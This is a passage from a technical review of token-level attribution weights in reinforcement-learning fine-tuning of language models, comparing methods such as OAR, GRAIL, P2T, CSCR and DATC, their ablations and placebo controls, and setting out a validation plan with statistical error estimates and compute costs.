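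This is a fairly independent test, because OAR's scores hold the rest of the response fixed and the test doesn't. But it is probably biased against entropy. When the model is almost certain of a token, its second choice is usually a mistake, such as a 5 after "2 + 2 =", but when it is uncertain, the second choice is often an equally good way to continue. Entropy ranks the near-certain tokens last, so it was unlikely to do well. The test also doesn't cover wrong responses, where a good score would have to identify the error.

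The same test ranks three definitions of the answer that OAR could use. The average of the logits over the answer found the most critical tokens, followed by the logits at the last position and then the likelihood of the answer. Accuracy after training followed the same order, with 78.4%, 78.0% and 77.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. This is consistent with the idea that better scores help, but three runs would match this order by chance one time in six.

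Yang and colleagues report correlations instead. Within a task, the average weight of a response's five highest-weighted tokens correlated weakly with whether the answer was correct (0.18 to 0.35). Across six tasks, typical weight had a correlation of 0.65 with improvement over DPO, but with six points, a correlation that strong arises by chance about one time in six. Neither correlation shows that the highly weighted tokens influenced anything.

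Pala and colleagues provide better evidence by deliberately making GRAIL's scores worse. They took the gradients at deeper layers of Qwen3-4B instead of at the input embeddings, which cuts off the paths through lower layers by which early tokens influence the answer. The second column of results leaves out AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems that makes up a sixth of the average.

| Where GRAIL takes its gradients | Average of six benchmarks | Average without AIME 2024 |
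|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| First hidden layer | 56.0 | 61.4 |
| Middle layer | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| Second-to-last layer | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| No gradients (GRPO) | 55.2 | 60.7 |

This ablation is close to a placebo control because it changes only the scores and keeps the normalization, the clipping and presumably the maximum weight for answer tokens. With gradients from the middle layer, the gain disappears, and with gradients from the second-to-last layer, the model does worse than with uniform weights. The hand-set weights by themselves therefore can't explain GRAIL's gain on all responses. Leaving out AIME makes the differences smaller but doesn't change their order.

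For P2T, the reference point decides whether there is a gain at all. Wu and colleagues replaced tokens with four different null embeddings:

| Null embedding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3 |
| No division among tokens | 50.6 |

Using the end-of-turn token as the reference point eliminated the gain, which supports Wu and colleagues' argument against it. The all-zero vector, which GRAIL and the gradient version of OAR implicitly use as their reference point, preserved only 0.8 points of the 3.2-point gain. Those two methods may not lose as much, because they take gradients from a different kind of model, but neither has been tried with a padding token as the reference.

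Wu and colleagues also compared process reward models. Accuracy ranged from 53.8% with the best to 50.0% with the worst, a spread about as large as the gain from dividing up the reward. But a weaker reward model gives worse step ratings as well as worse gradients, and only the best model was also run with step ratings alone.

### The strength of the weights

How a method turns scores into weights can matter more than the scores. OAR's gate reduces the weights of tokens below a threshold τ and raises those above it. With τ = 0 the gate only boosts, and with τ = 1 it only suppresses. The results for the gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B were:

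| Threshold | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (boost only) | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| 0.7 | 89.8 | 74.2 |
| 1 (suppress only) | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| Uniform weights (GRPO) | 90.5 | 75.8 |

Every row except the last uses the same scoring method, yet three of the four thresholds did worse than GRPO. Changing the threshold shifted MATH500 accuracy by almost 17 points, while the difference between gradient and random weights in the main experiment was 3.5 points. A researcher who had tried only τ = 0.7 would have concluded that attribution weights don't work. Tuning also gives a weighted method more chances to do well than uniform weighting, which has no threshold to tune.

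The boost-only run was unstable, and the OAR paper describes this setting as prone to collapse. This is odd because the setting nearest to uniform weighting had the worst result. With the boost of 2 used in the main experiments, the largest weight in a response is at most three times the smallest, and lower thresholds generally gave less concentrated weights. Too much concentration therefore can't explain the failure, and one run isn't enough to rule out chance.

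P2T is much less sensitive. Accuracy stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% as the redistribution strength η rose from 0.25 to 1. These four similar results suggest that chance variation between runs is small, which makes the 3.2-point gain more believable. In a step of 50 tokens, the average bonus is 0.5% of the step reward at η = 0.25 and 2% at η = 1. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points at η = 0.25, but it is puzzling that quadrupling η brought no further gain. A gain from better credit should grow with the bonus at first, unless a few tokens with very large shares account for nearly all of the gain.

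DATC was best with a maximum weight of 4. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 41.5% with a maximum of 2 and 46.0% with a maximum of 8, so it beat GRPO's 37.4% at every maximum tested.

### Weights on right and wrong responses

GRAIL's results depend heavily on which responses receive the weights:

| Responses with GRAIL weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Correct only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
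| Wrong only | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| All | 58.2 | 58.8 |

Pala and colleagues infer that the scores are better at finding errors than at finding the steps that made a solution succeed. Two other explanations fit the results equally well. One is that outcome-dependent weights bias the model against high-scoring tokens in the wrong-only run and toward them in the correct-only run. If high scores partly reflect an artifact, discouraging those tokens could help and encouraging them could hurt, even if the scores locate no errors.

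The hand-set weights also differ between the runs. In the wrong-only run, each wrong final answer gets five times the usual penalty, while correct answers get the usual reinforcement. The layer ablation doesn't test the effect of this difference, because it applied the weights to all responses. A wrong-only run with the hand-set weights and no gradients would show how much of the 62.0% comes from the gradients.

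An ablation of DATC shows how severe this kind of bias can become. Hu and colleagues kept the lengths of the vectors gₜ and kₜ but dropped the angle between them, which made every score positive. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 1.5%, below the model's 7.0% before reinforcement learning. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, tokens with long vectors got high weights in good responses and low weights in bad ones, so training made them more likely even if they didn't affect the reward. With the angle restored, the same mechanism raises the probability of tokens that the reward model's gradient supports, as DATC is designed to do. This also explains why the reward model's score rises so dependably.

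### Less weight for sensitive tokens

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* gives sensitive tokens less weight, while OAR gives them more, but the two methods define sensitivity differently. OAR measures how much a token changes the answer. The paper's method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), measures how much a token's probability changes when a statement about the outcome is added to the prompt. One version of the statement describes the solution as brilliant and correct, and the other describes it as terrible and wrong. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two absolute changes in its log-probability.

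If these changes carried information about correctness, praise and criticism should push a token in opposite directions. In 400 responses, 91% to 96% of the tokens that reacted clearly to both moved in the same direction under praise as under criticism. Words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" reacted most, while digits and arithmetic signs hardly reacted. The paper concludes that sensitivity marks replaceable wording, which should get less credit than the calculation itself.

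In practice, CSCR and OAR may agree more than they differ, since OAR also tends to give mathematical symbols high weights and connecting words low ones. The larger conflict is with the entropy method, which gives easily replaced words more credit rather than less, because the model is often uncertain about them. Both approaches beat GRPO in their own experiments.

CSCR leaves a token's raw weight at 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise sets it to

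w = 1 − γ(1 − exp(−10(s − 0.05)))

with γ = 0.2, before rescaling the weights to average 1. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average over five competition benchmarks was 53.7%, compared with 49.0% for GRPO. On Qwen3-4B it was 73.3% compared with 71.2%. CSCR was ahead on every benchmark. Each problem had 32 attempts, so chance in answering plays a smaller role than in GRAIL's tests, which used three.

These are large effects for such a small intervention. No raw weight falls by more than 20%, and only 15% to 18% of tokens in the 400 responses were above the threshold. At most 3.5% of the credit moves, and the other tokens gain less than 4% each. Yet CSCR improved the smaller model by 6 points over its starting point, while GRPO improved it by only 1.3. OAR's random weights changed credit far more and had no effect, so the location of CSCR's small changes would have to matter a great deal.

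The paper's ablation casts some doubt on that. Giving the sensitive tokens up to 20% more weight instead of less also beat GRPO, though by a smaller margin. If these tokens deserve less credit, that run should have done worse than uniform weighting. A regularization effect from any small change to the weights would explain both results, but the main experiments don't include random weights, which could test this. Larger reductions, of up to 50% or 100%, made training collapse, while increases of the same size raised the model's uncertainty and brought little improvement.

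Another experiment in the paper shows that an error in sign can do much more damage than an error in size. It used the correct answer as the added information and matched the sign of the most sensitive tokens' advantage to the sign of their change in probability, whatever the checker had decided. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens. In every version, the reward fell from about 0.8 to zero within roughly 30 updates, and the model ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". Most attribution methods keep their weights positive, which protects them from this collapse.

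### Repeated runs and replications

Few of these studies can say how much their results would vary if they repeated the training. The table lists the controls in each.

| Method | Uniform weights | Random or shuffled weights | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO | Yes | Random | None reported |
| OAR | Yes | Random, with a narrower range | None reported |
| GRAIL | Yes | No | None; one seed listed |
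| P2T | Yes, with the same step ratings | No | None reported |
| CSCR | Yes | Not in the main experiments | None in the main experiments |
| DATC | Yes | Shuffled | Three for DATC, none shown for GRPO |

Pala and colleagues support GRAIL with a significance test across all 30 model-benchmark combinations, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. But the six results for each model come from the same trained network, so if one GRPO run went badly, all six comparisons would favour GRAIL. The test shows that these trained networks differ, but it doesn't show that retraining them would produce the same difference.

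Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. An AIME 2024 score is based on 90 answers, three for each of 30 problems. GRAIL's best result on Qwen3-8B, 47.8% against 36.7% for GRPO, amounts to 43 correct answers instead of 33. The ten additional correct answers account for 1.9 points of GRAIL's 4.3-point lead over GRPO in overall average.

Other groups have rerun two of the methods, each time as a baseline for their own method. Pala and colleagues tested the gradient version of OAR. On Qwen3-4B it scored 57.4% to GRPO's 55.2%, a gain similar to the one its developers reported, but on Qwen3-8B it scored lower than GRPO, 55.8% to 57.7%. These tests used different models and training data from the original experiments and raised the maximum response length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. OAR's threshold may need retuning for such changes, and even in the original experiments OAR did worse than GRPO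 at some thresholds.

OAR's lead over GRAIL is also smaller when both methods weight all responses. Pala and colleagues report leads of 1.5 and 6.3 points, but they compare OAR, which weights all responses, with the version of GRAIL that weights only wrong ones. Against the version of GRAIL that weights all responses, the leads are 0.8 and 3.0 points.

Hu and colleagues reran P2T on Qwen3-14B-Base and found almost no difference from GRPO. P2T had a win rate of 36.4% on AlpacaEval and 29.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 37.4% and 28.5% for GRPO. This doesn't contradict the original result on mathematics, because there a process reward model rated every step, while here the reward model rated whole responses to general requests. If P2T spreads its bonus over a response of 500 tokens instead of a step of 50, the average token gets only 0.1% more than the shared reward, so the scores have little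 effect.

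## What validation a pipeline with attribution weights needs

A team can catch most of the known faults in attribution weights before training anything. The tests below are in the order a team would run them, from quick checks on the scorer to repeated training runs. No published standard sets passing scores for these tests, so the stopping rules are judgments, and a team should set its own before seeing any results.

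### Before training: targets, shifts and reference points

The scores have to explain an output that the objective depends on. A team can check this with planted examples, such as 100 pairs of answers that differ in one decisive word ("two tablets" and "twenty tablets"). A useful score ranks that word near the top of its answer. Uninformative scores put it at the 50th percentile on average, with a standard error of about 3 points over 100 examples. If the average isn't clearly above 50, the team should choose another output to explain. TI-DPO would pass only if the decisive word happened to affect the prediction of the last token.

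The randomization and shift tests described earlier should run on the actual scorer. For a language model, one version of the logit shift takes a few lines of code. The logit of token v is the product of a row Wᵥ of the output matrix and the model's last hidden state h. Adding the same vector u to every row gives

(Wᵥ + u) · h = zᵥ + u · h

Shifting all logits at a position equally should leave the weights unchanged. If they change by more than a rounding error, the team should switch to log-probabilities or differences between logits.

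The randomization test should compare the final weights, after clipping and normalization, because training uses those. GRAIL's standardization gives scores from a random network the same spread as scores from the trained one, so the two can differ only in how they rank the tokens. Both networks may also give higher weights to tokens at the ends of a response, so the team should first subtract the average weight at each position. If the two networks' rankings still agree about as closely as rankings from two runs of the real scorer, the weights don't depend on what the model has learned.

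To test the reference point, the team can measure how much credit moves when it switches from one sensible reference to another:

M(w, w′) = (1/2T) Σ |wₜ − w′ₜ|

Suppose four tokens get weights of 2, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67 when the reference is padding, and 0.67, 2, 0.67 and 0.67 when it is the average embedding. Each set moves 25% of the credit relative to uniform weights, but the two sets differ from each other by 33%. The arbitrary choice of reference then matters more than the decision to use weights, which is a reason to stop.

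### Before training: the measured effect of replacing tokens

The most informative check compares each token's weight with what happens when the model writes a different token in its place. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* acknowledges that replacing a token with padding may produce text unlike the model's usual input. Sampling the replacement from the model avoids this problem.

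For example, a team could take 100 responses, half of them correct, and choose ten positions in each, five with high weights and five with low. From each position, the model writes eight continuations after the original token and eight after an alternative token. The difference in success rate between the two sets measures the token's effect. The continuations after the original token are necessary because a response that succeeded once may fail on a second attempt even if no token is changed. The OAR paper's check omits them, so some of its "critical" tokens may just come before steps that the model often gets wrong.

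With eight continuations each, a single effect has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, which is too large to judge one token. But among the correct responses, sampling the continuations adds a standard error of only about 2 points to the difference between the average effects of 250 high-weight and 250 low-weight tokens. The averages should keep the signs of the effects, because absolute values would make noise look like influence. In wrong responses, a token that caused the error should have a negative effect. If high-weight tokens matter no more than low-weight tokens at similar positions, the team has no reason to train on the weights.

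### Remove-and-retrain and its weaknesses

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a well-known test for image models, handles unfamiliar inputs differently. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) rank the pixels of every training and test image by their scores, replace the highest-scoring ones with the average color and train a new network on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates better scores.

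The control with random scores shows why retraining matters. An existing photo classifier was only 0.5% accurate on images with a random 90% of their pixels replaced. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for intact images. Most of the existing classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from lost information. After retraining, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores. Two other methods did much better, one using the squares of many noisy gradients and the other using their variance.

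ROAR resembles training on attribution weights more than most faithfulness tests do, because the scores determine what a network learns from. But a good ROAR result doesn't prove that the scores are faithful to the original model. If two pixels carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on that pixel and not the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and look for sudden drops in accuracy as they remove more pixels.

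The shape of the removed area also carries information about the class. If the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels marked by a good map removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It classified almost 80% of small photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods, with a correlation of −0.01.

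When Rong and colleagues instead filled the holes with noisy averages of neighboring pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61. Skipping retraining left it almost as high and took under 1% of the computing time. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this way of filling holes works only for images. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) finds that the rankings of saliency methods still vary across combinations of dataset and model.

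*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that ROAR is also biased towards blurred saliency maps. Blurring can't add any information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 with the corrected filling. When pixels are removed according to a blurred map, they form connected areas, and losing these destroys more of an object than losing scattered pixels does. On bird photographs, a network trained without a random half of the pixels reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the missing half was a single rectangle.

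For language models, ROAR is a poor use of computing time. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Sampling replacement tokens from the model also avoids unfamiliar inputs and takes less compute. The rectangle result still matters for designing placebo weights, because if high weights come in runs of neighboring tokens, a placebo that scatters them differs from the real weights in clustering as well as location.

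### During training

The team should rescore the same few hundred stored responses at several checkpoints. Because the text stays the same, any change in the scores comes from the scorer. A second set of newly written responses shows whether the model has started to write more of the tokens that get high weights.

Weight concentration needs two measures. The OAR paper tracks the effective-token ratio and the share of the total absolute advantage that goes to the top 10% of tokens. Similar ratios can occur with very different shares. Suppose 100 tokens have weights that add up to 100. If 10 tokens have a weight of 5.5 each and the rest have 0.5, the ratio is 0.31 and the top 10% have 55% of the total. If one token has a weight of 15 and the others split the remainder equally, the ratio is 0.34, but the top 10% have only 23%. A sudden change in either measure is a reason to pause and look at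 the tokens responsible. High concentration alone isn't, because a few tokens may really decide the answer.

The team should plot the average weight at each position separately for correct and wrong responses, leaving out the text after the final answer. This would reveal a positional bias like GRAIL's U-shaped curve and any dependence of the weights on the outcome. If the curve grows steeper during training, the team should repeat the replacement test at the positions where it steepened. If the measured effects there are no larger than before, an artifact is growing.

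To check that the ranking is stable, the team needs two correlations. The first is between two runs of the scorer on the same text at the same checkpoint, with new noise if the method uses noise. The second is between scores for the same text at different checkpoints. If the correlation is 0.9 between repeated runs but only 0.4 between checkpoints, the scores are changing with the model, which may be legitimate. If it is only 0.4 between repeated runs, the weights are mostly noise, and the team should pause training until it has averaged the scores over more draws.

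A live scorer also needs a check for feedback, which can be done by comparing its weights with those a frozen copy of the starting model gives the same stored text. If the live weights for some kind of token, such as "Therefore", keep rising relative to the frozen ones, but replacing those tokens has no more effect than before, the feedback loop is amplifying an artifact.

### A precedent from network pruning

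Pruning removes most of a network's parameters to save computing time. Some methods score the parameters before training and keep only those with the highest scores. One of them, SNIP, scores each parameter by multiplying it by its loss gradient and taking the absolute value. This is gradient × input applied to parameters instead of tokens.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores find the right parameters in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. Accuracy didn't fall when they kept the number of surviving parameters in each layer but chose the survivors at random, or when they computed the scores from images with scrambled pixels and random labels. They then replaced the scores with a simple rule that keeps a smaller share of parameters in deeper layers. With 90% of a network's parameters removed, this rule gave 92.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.81% for SNIP.

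In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) independently found the same for SNIP and three other methods. The papers that introduced SNIP and two of the others had not reported this kind of shuffling. All four methods generally beat choosing parameters at random from the whole network, and this weaker control had made them appear to select individual parameters. The useful information was the share of parameters to keep in each layer. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) suggest that the methods tolerate shuffling because it hardly changes the distribution of the surviving parameters' values.

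Shuffling does reduce accuracy for some methods, however. Su and colleagues found that even a milder test, which shuffled the values of the surviving parameters, lowered the accuracy of a method that prunes after training from 94.1% to 92.4%. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a newer method that consistently beats its own shuffled versions. Frankle and colleagues found that SNIP, too, became sensitive to shuffling when they applied it later in training. A formula's scores can therefore become informative as training proceeds, which is another reason to repeat the tests at checkpoints.

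### After training: matched placebo weights

A token's position in a response may play the role that the layer plays in pruning. A team should therefore compare its weights with several placebos that each preserve a different property. If the real weights don't outperform a placebo, the property that placebo preserves may be enough to explain the gain.

| Control | What it preserves | Explanation it tests |
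|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Total credit | The weights add nothing |
| Real weights, shuffled within each response | Their exact values | Any uneven weights would help |
| Real weights, moved along by a random number of tokens | Their values and most runs of high weights | Any weights with such runs would help |
| Average weight at each position | The position curve | Position is enough |
| Scores from a model with randomized parameters | Effects of architecture, position and token embeddings | Nothing the model has learned is needed |

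Scores from a randomized model have a different spread, so the team should use only their order. If the real weights in a response are 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the token with the highest randomized score gets 2, the next gets 1, and so on. The placebo then has the same concentration as the real weights. The team should keep any hand-set weights, such as GRAIL's maximum for answer tokens, in every run except the one with uniform weights. One more run, with the hand-set weights kept and all others uniform, would measure what the hand-set weights contribute. If the real weights differ between correct and wrong responses, the team should compute the position curve separately for each group.

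The real weights should beat uniform weights as well as a placebo, because the existing random-weight runs show that a placebo can do harm. If the real weights beat uniform weights but only match the position curve, the team can drop the scorer and keep the curve, which takes almost no compute.

Validation also needs a rule for when two methods count as tied. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance. For example, a team might decide that differences below 1 point don't matter, and call two methods equal only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies between −1 and 1. Without such a rule, a small, noisy experiment would seem to show that all the methods are equal.

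### Judging the final model

The saliency method used in training is poorly suited to evaluating the final model, because training may have changed the scores without changing what the model relies on. A pipeline that trained on gradient scores should use token replacement for the final comparison, and one that trained on scores from replacing tokens with padding could use gradients and replacement with sampled tokens. The model trained with uniform weights needs the same tests, since saliency scores also change during ordinary training.

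Behavior on new data is harder to distort. For mathematics, a team can change the numbers in a problem, add an irrelevant sentence or use problems published after the training data. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and linked the drop to overfitting to the older test. If the advantage over uniform weights disappears on new problems, the weights may have helped the model fit familiar ones.

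If the weights favour certain words, the team also needs to test whether those words improve accuracy. It can find the words that the model writes much more often than the model trained with uniform weights does, and block them during generation. If accuracy doesn't change, training probably rewarded those words because of their weights, not because they helped.

### How uncertain an AIME result is

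On Qwen3-4B, Pala and colleagues report an AIME 2024 score of 36.67% for GRAIL and 27.78% for GRPO. With three answers to each of 30 problems, these are 33 and 25 correct answers out of 90. If all the answers were independent, a score p would have the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/90)

This gives 5.1 points for GRAIL, 4.7 for GRPO and 6.9 for the difference of 8.9 points.

But answers to the same problem are related, because an easy problem tends to produce three correct answers and a hard one none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each problem first. With yᵢ as the average for problem i and ȳ as the overall score, the standard error becomes

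SE = √( Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (30 · 29) )

We can find the range of the standard error without results for individual problems, because Pala and colleagues also report how many problems each model solved at least once. GRPO solved 13 problems, with 25 correct answers in total. Those answers are spread most evenly if 12 problems have two each and one has one, and least evenly if six have three each and seven have one. GRAIL solved 16 problems, with 33 correct answers. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

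| Source of uncertainty | GRPO | GRAIL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 answers treated as independent | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Answers grouped by problem | 6.0–7.2 | 6.5–7.7 | 8.8–10.5 |
| New answers to the same 30 problems | 2.9–4.0 | 3.1–4.3 | 4.3–5.9 |

Even with the smallest value in the second row, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 26 points. Treating the answers as independent understates the standard error by 21% to 34%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

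The second row overstates the uncertainty because both models answered the same problems. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the per-problem differences, which removes the variation in difficulty that the models share. *evalci* (2026) provides software for such comparisons. Pairing can't remove the randomness in the answers themselves, which is shown in the third row. The 8.9-point difference is therefore at best 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors, so this benchmark alone can't establish that GRAIL's trained model is better.

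Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of three would reduce the last value in the third row to between 1.3 and 1.8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's AIME 2024 scores varied by 5 to 15 points between evaluation runs with one answer per problem, and they recommend at least ten runs. Even with eight answers per problem, one unchanged model scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% in three evaluations in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

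### Why more benchmarks don't replace more training runs

None of these standard errors includes the variation from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that differed only in their random seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a larger spread than the effect of any change to the data or the training recipe in that study.

GRAIL's significance test treats 30 benchmark results as independent, although they come from only five pairs of training runs. If GRAIL had no effect, and chance variation in training raised or lowered all six of a model's scores together, GRAIL would score higher on all five models one time in 32. The test would put the probability of that result at about one in a billion.

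It's better to treat each model's average gain as a single observation. The five gains lie between 2.6 and 4.3 points, and a t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The p-value rises to about 0.005 if the two Qwen3 models use the version that weights all responses. With only five values, the test relies on the assumption that the gains are roughly normally distributed, but the result is still fairly good evidence that GRAIL beats GRPO on average across models like these. It isn't evidence about a difference measured on a single model, such as the difference between two rows of an ablation, and placebo comparisons are usually made on a single model.

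The number of training runs needed per method depends on the standard deviation s between runs and the smallest difference d worth detecting:

R ≈ 16 (s/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. For a difference of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4.4, as in the three runs above, each method needs about 34 runs. With a standard deviation of 1.1, as for Hu and colleagues' DATC on AlpacaEval, the formula gives about two, but the uncertainty from estimating the standard deviation with so few runs raises this to about four. A team should therefore start with three or four runs with uniform weights to measure the variation. Comparing these runs with each other also serves as a null test. If the analysis finds significant differences between them, its error bars are too small.

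### What the plan costs

Pala and colleagues' training times allow a rough estimate of the compute needed. On four H200 GPUs, training Qwen3-8B took 2.5 hours with GRPO (10 GPU-hours) and 4 hours with GRAIL (16 GPU-hours). Runs with the real, shuffled or randomized weights need gradients and take about 16 GPU-hours each, while runs with uniform weights or the position curve take about 10. One run of each adds up to 68 GPU-hours, and four of each to 272. Four more runs, with the weights moved along the response, would bring the total to 336.

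The replacement test described above needs 16,000 continuations, each about half a response long on average. This is fewer tokens than one training run generates, so three such tests should add at most 30 GPU-hours. The full plan then takes about 370 GPU-hours before the final evaluation, about 14 times the 26 GPU-hours needed for one run each of GRPO and GRAIL. That is still little compared with the compute wasted by using a misleading method on a much larger model. Validating scores that are computed by replacing every token in turn takes far more compute.

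A team with less computing time can use a smaller model and keep the parts that are most likely to change its decision:

- the planted examples, the logit shift and one replacement test before training
- concentration and position curves during training, which come almost free with the weights
- four runs each with real, shuffled and uniform weights
- a paired evaluation on several hundred problems, including some that are newer than the training data

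The 12 training runs would take about 107 GPU-hours on Qwen3-4B. If even that is too much compute, the replacement test should come before any training run, because weights that fail it aren't worth comparing with a placebo.
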